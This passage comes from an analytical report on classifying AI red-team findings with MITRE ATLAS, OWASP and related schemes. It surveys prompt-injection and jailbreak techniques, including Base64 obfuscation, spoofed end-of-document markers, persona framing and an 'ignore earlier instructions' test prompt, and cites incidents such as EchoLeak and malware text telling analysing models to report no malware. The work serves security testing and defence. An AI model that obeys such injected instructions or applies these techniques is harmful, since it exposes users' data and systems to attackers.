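If the 573 findings include 152 refusals, the problem is worse, because those refusals would be labelled "LLM Jailbreak". ATLAS labels describe what an attacker does, so the label could be correct for a failed attempt, but a manager reading a list of findings would more likely think the jailbreak worked.

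The lack of detail comes partly from ATLAS itself, as well as from Dreadnode's preset labels. MITRE's jailbreak entry covers role play, gradual escalation, encoding and translation, which account for most of what the agent tried, so a careful human tester would have had trouble distinguishing these attacks with ATLAS alone. The tester could have added AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation, to the Base64 attacks, since MITRE mentions that encoding by name. ATLAS also has separate entries for financial, reputational, societal and user harm, but a laboratory test causes none of these harms.

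The labels fit the biased job advert worst. In Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* table, which matches each type of goal with labels, bias has only one label, MS-2.11 from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and none from ATLAS. That seems sensible, because a model can write a biased advert for an employer who never tried to attack it. But the case study lists the two ATLAS labels and a different NIST label, MS-2.7. The attack methods' preset labels seem to have taken priority over the table, or the case study's list is incomplete.

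### Wrong names and mixed editions

Comparing Dreadnode's names for ATLAS techniques with MITRE's July 2026 data turns up several differences.

| Identifier | Dreadnode's name | MITRE's name |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0049 | Supply Chain Compromise | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| AML.T0053 | Exploit LLM Plugin/Tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| AML.T0048 | Data Exfiltration | External Harms |
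| AML.T0043 | Adversarial Input Crafting | Craft Adversarial Data |

The first two names come from the paper and the others from the *Compliance* page. The name for AML.T0053 resembles the one MITRE used before September 2025, and the name for AML.T0043 is a paraphrase. Those differences matter little, but the other two names change the meaning.

The *Goal Categories* table assigns AML.T0049 to supply-chain findings such as poisoned add-ons, for which ATLAS has AML.T0010, and to a category that includes removing watermarks and extracting training data. The paper's error with AML.T0049 may therefore not be just a slip, although the *Compliance* page gives the technique's name correctly. MITRE links AML.T0049 to T1190 in ATT&CK, so a program that followed the link would report a poisoned add-on as an attack on a public web server, and the security team might then search the wrong logs.

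Dreadnode's pages also give different labels to a common test in which an attacker tries to extract the system prompt. The *Compliance* page labels it as direct injection, while the *Goal Categories* table labels it as indirect. Direct is correct when the tester types the request, as in Dreadnode's example. Neither page uses AML.T0056, MITRE's entry for system prompt extraction.

The OWASP labels appear to mix editions. The table uses LLM06 for both tool misuse and leaked credentials. In OWASP's 2025 list, LLM06 is Excessive Agency, which fits tool misuse. Leaked credentials fit the 2023 list, where LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure. A client's report would put both kinds of finding in one column.

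None of these errors affects the two ATLAS labels in the Llama Scout test, but they would matter in a test of an agent or a software supply chain, where ATLAS labels add the most. Automated labelling repeats such mistakes consistently, whereas a human tester who mislabels a finding may do it differently the next time. Dreadnode can therefore correct a wrong entry once, and could then relabel every finding that used it.

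### What human review can correct

Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can hallucinate, exaggerate severity or misclassify a reply, and they use human review to correct it. An operator can change a finding's outcome or severity and record the reason, and the software then recalculates the totals. Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* adds that the judge can underrate a dangerous reply. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

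It is a reasonable answer, but they don't report how many findings anyone reviewed in the test or how many verdicts changed. Reading all 573 findings during the three-hour run would have left about 19 seconds for each, and some of the replies contain long passages of code.

Reviewers also need a rule for borderline cases. In the walk-through, the model warned that keyloggers can be malicious and then supplied one. The *Case Study* suggests that an operator might change the label from jailbreak to partial success if the warning seems sufficient. The later version calls the disclaimer "decorative" because the code still works. Two careful reviewers, each following a different version, could calculate different success rates from the same replies.

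Dreadnode doesn't list the framework labels among the things an operator can edit. A reviewer could therefore lower the severity of the biased job advert but might be unable to remove the jailbreak label.

A client could have a reviewer check only a random 100 of the 421 successes and 100 of the 253 refusals, without seeing the judge's scores. If 90 of the successes proved genuine, the judge's precision would probably be between 84% and 96%, and the refusals would show how many successes the judge missed. At two minutes per reply, the review would take nearly seven hours, more than twice as long as the attacks. Gao recommends that researchers publish precision and recall from a human-labelled sample like this.

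### Which clients need these labels

Dheekonda and colleagues say readers of the results increasingly include compliance officers, executives and product managers, who need organised findings instead of raw output. HackerOne, a security company that offers similar mapping, gives the same reason in *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, writing that boards and regulators expect structured reports that a company can defend. Mindgard's product *MITRE Atlas™ Adviser* also attaches framework labels to attack results.

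A broad label may be enough for a compliance officer, because it shows that the company tested for a recognised type of attack, and the stored prompt and reply provide evidence. Dreadnode suggests using the labels to report to regulators, find gaps in testing, compare versions and decide whether to release a model.

The software's measure of gaps is less reliable. It shows what percentage of each framework's categories a test covered. In Dreadnode's example, one OWASP category counts as 17%, or one in six, although the OWASP list has ten. The paper names six categories that the software can assign, which probably explains the figure. Measured against the full list, coverage is 10%. If the software treats ATLAS the same way, the two labels from the Llama Scout test would cover half of the four techniques named in the paper, even though ATLAS contains dozens more.

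The labels are much less useful to a security team that has to detect attacks, because it needs to know what happened at each step and what evidence that step left, as in MITRE's records of the Copilot attacks. Here every attack is a conversation with a model, and the two labels don't show whether the attacker used role play or a foreign language. HackerOne warns that forcing a complex injection into an old category loses the context of how the system failed. The same can happen with a new category if software assigns it from a preset list.

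Dreadnode provides the prompts, replies and success rates for each transform, which the people who train or configure the model need. In the Llama Scout test, requests with no transform worked 80% of the time by Dreadnode's count, and the persona and role-play transforms worked 100% of the time. This suggests that the developers should first strengthen the model's resistance to plain requests, which they could not have learned from the ATLAS labels.

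By November 2026, Dreadnode advertised more than 100 attack methods, over twice as many as in May. A client who ran the agent in both months could see a higher success rate because the attacks had improved, even if the model hadn't changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparisons like this, between numbers that don't measure the same thing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a complete procedure, from running the model to grading its answers, because choices outside the attacks can also change the result.

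Dreadnode's software stores the script for each test, so a client can rerun the May attacks on a newer model. To compare the two rates, the same judge has to score both sets of replies under the same instructions. If Dreadnode replaces the judge with a better one, the client should first have the new judge rescore the old replies.

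## What technique labels measure and what they miss

Dreadnode's software attached the same two ATLAS labels to every finding in its test, and Promptfoo puts questions about illegal drugs under a tactic that covers attackers' preparations. Better software could fix both problems. But even a correct label records only that a tester used a general method, not whether real attackers use it or how many versions of it the tester tried.

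### Whom the testers emulate

A firm that wants to copy a real attacker could start with the incidents in ATLAS. In MITRE's July 2026 data, case studies AML.CS0026 to AML.CS0049, roughly a third of the catalogue, include 16 exercises and 8 incidents. Judging by their summaries, injected instructions are central to 11 of the exercises but only one of the incidents.

That incident involved Skynet, malware that someone uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained text telling any language model that analysed the file to report finding no malware. Check Point discovered the text and found that it didn't work on the models the company tried. The malware also looked unfinished, since it printed the files it collected instead of sending them anywhere.

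A looser count adds two exercises and one more incident. In the exercises, researchers reached a victim's assistant through stolen login tokens or an open control panel. In the incident, in July 2025, someone slipped code into Amazon Q's extension for programmers. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included the code in an official release, but a syntax error kept it from running. Even this count has only 13 exercises and two incidents, and neither incident seems to have harmed anyone.

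The other six incidents are better models for emulation, but not for testing an assistant. In one, criminals used stolen passwords to run language models on other people's cloud accounts, at a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day. In another, the Russian group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that used a language model to write its commands. A firm could copy either attack and check whether the client noticed. A firm that recreates EchoLeak or the calendar attack is copying other testers rather than real attackers.

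Real attackers plant injections, as the websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons showed. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection research, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. It also cites Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures count planted injections and don't measure how often assistants obeyed them.

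The word "incident" can refer to a researcher's demonstration as well as a crime. Damianakis and Psounis list 13 disclosed incidents of prompt injection since 2024, but they credit all 13 to researchers. ATLAS classes at least four of them as exercises, including EchoLeak and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw. A client who read both sources could easily count the same demonstration twice, as research and as a crime.

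### OWASP's explanation for the low count

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP ranked prompt injection first in August 2026 despite few recorded incidents. OWASP explains that fewer clean exploits reach public databases because "teams fight injection hard".

In two public competitions where people attacked defended models, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their goal, according to Damianakis and Psounis. This gives some support to the view that most attempts against a defended system fail. Failed attempts rarely become public incidents.

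Defensive effort alone can't explain why practitioners' concern about injection doesn't match the incident record, because companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, and OWASP says that concern about leaks closely matches the record. The explanation also fits almost any result, since a high count would be taken to show that injection is dangerous and a low count that teams are fighting it. OWASP could test it by comparing companies with strong and weak defences. If effort keeps the count down, companies that make little effort should report many more successful injections.

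Poor detection could also keep the count low. A company that lost data through an attack like EchoLeak would probably not have noticed, and if it had, it might have recorded a data leak instead of an injection. Or injections may be rare because attackers find stolen passwords easier to use. A company needs better logs if injections go undetected, but should probably deal with passwords first if injections are rare.

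### Six ways to build an injection

Testers have few real attackers to copy, so they need another way to choose which injections to try. PIAtlas, a catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. For example, an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address can keep that request the same and change six other things about the text. The last column of the table, which is not part of PIAtlas, gives the closest ATLAS entry apart from prompt injection itself.

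| PIAtlas class | What the attacker changes | Example | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presents the order as one more step in the user's task | None |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Imitates the marker that ends a tool's result | AML.T0071, for false document extracts |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Encodes the order in Base64 | AML.T0068 |
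| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims to be the user's boss | None |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Says that the model is in a test environment | AML.T0054, for role play |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Forbids the model to ask for confirmation | AML.T0067, for dictated citations |

The six classes in PIAtlas contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and one attack can use several. By design, PIAtlas leaves out how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted and how the attacker found the wording.

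Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions to see which constructions people use. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 templates, which are attacks with the specific request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 came mostly from benchmarks and 4,000 came from a competition. The typical benchmark template combined two classes and three techniques.

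Damianakis and Psounis support their choice of six classes with a comparison of 44 earlier schemes, in which none of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nearly half of those categories describe something other than how an injection is constructed, such as the attacker's goal. Also, any injection that fits no other class goes into instruction manipulation by default, so an attack that worked in a new way could get a label without exposing a gap in the scheme. Damianakis and Psounis themselves call the six classes an approximation and accept that other numbers are possible. The 34 techniques are more useful to a tester than the classes because they are specific enough to try.

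### How much one ATLAS label can cover

Because ATLAS divides prompt injection only by source and trigger, a finding labelled AML.T0051.001 (indirect injection) could involve any of the 34 PIAtlas techniques. The 4,663 benchmark templates contain 631 combinations of techniques, although labelling errors probably account for some. In ATLAS, nearly all of these templates would come under AML.T0051.

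Damianakis and Psounis closely compare 29 schemes and find that only eight have a category for structural spoofing. ATLAS is one of them, but NIST's and OWASP's schemes are not. ATLAS's entry for obfuscation, AML.T0068, is less precise because it covers both Base64, which changes the text the model receives, and white text on a white page, which changes only what a person sees. PIAtlas treats white text as a matter of delivery instead.

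Four published attacks show what the injection label leaves out.

| Attack | PIAtlas classes | How the text works |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Instruction manipulation, social engineering | Addresses the human recipient and cites compliance as a reason not to mention the email |
| Slack AI (PromptArmor, 2024) | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing | States the attacker's wish as a rule and imitates a system error |
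| Claude operating a computer (HiddenLayer, 2024) | Instruction manipulation, obfuscation, scenario framing | Encodes a destructive command and says that the machine is a test environment |
| OpenClaw (HiddenLayer, 2026) | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing | Imitates the end of a web page, a user's message and the model's own reasoning |

All four are prompt injections (AML.T0051) in ATLAS, but a filter that decoded hidden commands would help against only the attack on Claude. A client who installed that filter and marked AML.T0051 as fixed would still be vulnerable to the other three.

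PIAtlas can also miss how an attack is delivered, which Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge is the clever part of many attacks. EchoLeak's PIAtlas classes don't cover the image that loaded automatically or the routing through Microsoft Teams, which ATLAS records as separate steps. Teams that monitor the network need those steps, though knowing how the injected prompt was constructed is what matters for training or filtering the model.

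### A full checklist with most constructions untried

Suppose a client wants evidence that a consultancy has tested the client's assistant against every relevant ATLAS technique. The testers write one prompt telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and answer with a particular word. They then make small changes to the prompt until they have marked every technique as tested.

| ATLAS entry | What the testers do | New PIAtlas techniques |
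|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.000 Direct | Type the order into the chat | Plain command, override |
| AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Save the same order in a document | None |
| AML.T0051.002 Triggered, and AML.T0094 for delayed instructions | Tell the assistant to wait for the user's next message | Execution rule |
| AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Ask for a test email instead of a word | None |
| AML.T0056 Extract LLM System Prompt | Ask for the system prompt | None |
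| AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | Tell the assistant to play a character without rules | Persona |
| AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Encode the order in Base64 | Encoding |
| AML.T0071 False RAG Entry Injection | Put a false end-of-document marker before the order | Delimiters |
| AML.T0067, for trusted parts of an answer | Dictate how the assistant cites the document | Forced format |

The testers have now ticked ten entries using seven of the 34 PIAtlas techniques. They can tick many of ATLAS's other entries for attacks on assistants without trying another PIAtlas technique. For data theft through a tool, they can ask the assistant to email a dummy file. Conventional steps such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts don't involve injected text. The client could receive a report with every entry ticked while 27 PIAtlas techniques remain untried, including all seven forms of social engineering,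 one of which appeared in EchoLeak.

Testing the remaining techniques need not take long. Twenty-nine attempts give a 95% chance of catching an injection that works 10% of the time. With 29 attempts per test, trying all 34 techniques both directly and indirectly would take 1,972 runs. Dreadnode's agent made more attempts than that in an hour against a model without tools, though testing a full assistant would be slower. Using one wording for each technique would still leave out most sub-techniques and combinations, but it would reveal far more than the checklist.

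### What people try against a live defence

The untried constructions matter because attackers change their methods when they meet a defence. In the LLMail-Inject competition, participants attacked a simulated email assistant with several kinds of protection and could revise their emails after seeing the results. Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of these emails with the benchmark templates.

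| Class | Benchmark templates | Competition emails |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |

Correcting for labelling errors lowers the competition's figures for obfuscation to 63% and social engineering to 59%, but the differences remain large. These percentages describe what people tried, and most entries failed, so they don't show which techniques worked. They also come from a single competition about email, and attackers of a coding agent might choose different techniques. Still, a test without social engineering would have left out a technique that most of these attackers used.

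Common benchmarks that test agents against attacks have similar gaps. InjecAgent and ASB rely almost entirely on instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo also includes social engineering and a little obfuscation, but no scenario framing or output coercion. A developer who reports a good score on one of these benchmarks has tested only two to four of the six classes.

The number of attacks in a benchmark can also overstate their variety. ASB supplied 2,000 of the labelled templates, but they repeat the same 400 tool names with different surrounding text. That works out to about five versions of the text, so a model that resisted all 2,000 templates might have learned to resist only those five versions.

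### A larger set of attacks and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding more successful attacks leads to a better defence. The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that write indirect injections. Both learn by trial and error, with a reward each time their text hijacks the target. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.95 against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, on which all the fixed attacks failed.

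He and colleagues ran both programs against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each program's attacks and tested both copies against three methods absent from the training. One used fixed text that imitated the markers in a chat. The other two rewrote their text up to about 250 times per task.

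*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team chose the 40 tasks in the final test because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. The results therefore reflect known weak spots rather than ordinary use. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method. The table gives the results for whichever of the three attacks did best.

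| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewarded for good behaviour | 7,132 | 4,282 | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen, copying correct examples | 7,132 | 4,282 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama, rewarded for good behaviour | 1,783 | 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama, copying correct examples | 1,783 | 1,671 | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

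The larger set produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. The two Llama sets were also almost the same size, so we can't learn much from them about the effect of a larger set. For Qwen, the two training methods gave opposite results. If two equally vulnerable models each faced a separate sample of 40 tasks, a gap as large as 19 against 11 would occur about one time in ten. The results support He and colleagues' claim that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they don't show that more attacks usually make the defence worse.

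Part of the largest gap may also reflect how much work each model still did, since an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities. After reward training, the copy of Qwen trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 for the original model, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53. After training on correct examples, Llama completed only 15 or 16 ordinary tasks, down from 39, so its low hijacking figures came with a large loss of usefulness. Reports should therefore give the attack success rate alongside the share of normal work the agent completes.

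He and colleagues attribute the weaker defence partly to repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these depended on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

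To measure variety, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They combined similar descriptions into a list of strategies, and had a model grade from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE, the researchers' own program, reached about 0.60. It gives an extra reward for successful attacks that the list can't explain. This result supports the researchers' explanation, but PIPETTE had an advantage because its training used a version of the same score.

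Agents trained with PIPETTE did much better. Attacks that kept rewriting their text hijacked these agents in at most 4 of the 40 tasks, and the retrained Qwen completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

ATLAS labels would not have shown the repetition. All 11,414 attacks that the two programs found against Qwen are indirect injections, so each would get the label AML.T0051.001 whether its strategy was new or repeated. A client whose supplier claims to have tested thousands of successful attacks should ask how many different strategies those attacks used and how the supplier counted the strategies.

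### Scores for whole frameworks

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, on how well they cover systems in which several agents work together. They first wrote a long technical description of such systems, then used a generative AI model to find threats in each part. A certified specialist in agents reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidates. They organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scored each framework on every item, using a three-point scale.

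OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first with 65.3%, ahead of ATLAS. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranked first for the development and operation of systems. No framework covered a majority of any category. Coverage was weakest for threats from unpredictable agent behavior, with an average score of 1.231, and for data leaks, at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues had expected an average of at least 2.

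The percentages are easy to misread. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the expected average suggests, 65.3% means an average score of 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that covered no threats would still score 33%. This would explain how OWASP's project ranked first with 65.3% even though no framework covered most of any category.

The method also makes low scores likely. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so they were partly measuring frameworks against a list of what earlier publications had left out. Many items are also design weaknesses rather than attacker actions, such as approval requests so frequent that people stop reading them, or a dashboard that gives safe and dangerous actions the same prominence. ATLAS catalogues attackers' behaviour, so it has little reason to include such weaknesses.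 The scores may help someone choose a checklist for designing a system of agents, but they can't show whether a tester can describe an attack accurately with ATLAS.

### How often labellers agree

Even a catalogue with the right entries is useful only if testers choose the same entry for the same behaviour. Researchers have had much longer to develop reliable labelling for ATT&CK than for ATLAS, but they have been slow to automate it. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review research on honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers do. They conclude that software can now turn these records into reports on attackers' behaviour, but that this work is still at an early, experimental stage, mainly because researchers lack large sets of labelled examples. They also warn that a single log entry often contains too little information to interpret.

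These difficulties concern commands on ordinary computers, and results from honeypot logs would not measure accuracy on language-model findings. A port scan leaves a recognisable command, whereas a prompt injection can be a polite paragraph whose effect depends on what the assistant was doing when it read the text.

PIAtlas comes closer to a test on injections, although it uses its own labels instead of ATLAS's. Damianakis labelled 300 of the records without seeing Claude's labels. The two sets matched exactly on 87.3% of records for the six classes, but on only 56% for techniques.

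Damianakis and Psounis also report a technique score of 0.92, which is much higher because it gives credit for partial matches. Measured against Damianakis's labels, 90% of Claude's technique labels were correct, and Claude found 94% of the ones he had chosen. If a record has about 3.5 labels and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect match is (0.90 × 0.94)^3.5, or about 56%. Errors compound in the same way when testers label an attack step by step. Two testers who agreed on each step 90% of the time would label all 12 steps of EchoLeak identically only 28% of the time.

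Consistent labels can also seem more accurate than they are. When Claude labelled 64 records twice, it chose the same techniques both times for 83% of them, but its agreement with Damianakis on the larger sample was 56%.

Only Damianakis, who helped design PIAtlas, labelled the sample, so the study can't show how often two people would choose the same label. Outside testers, who know the definitions less well, might agree less often. No published study appears to measure how often people agree when they assign ATLAS labels to findings about language models, but MITRE has labelled similar injections as *Indirect* in one of its records and *Triggered* in another.

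A consultancy could test how consistently its own staff apply labels by having two testers separately label the same 50 findings, working from the logs rather than a colleague's summary, and comparing their choices before they discuss them. It could then publish the rate of agreement for tactics, techniques and sub-techniques without revealing anything about its clients. If agreement were high for techniques but poor for sub-techniques, clients could still compare reports by technique and treat the sub-techniques as a rough guide.
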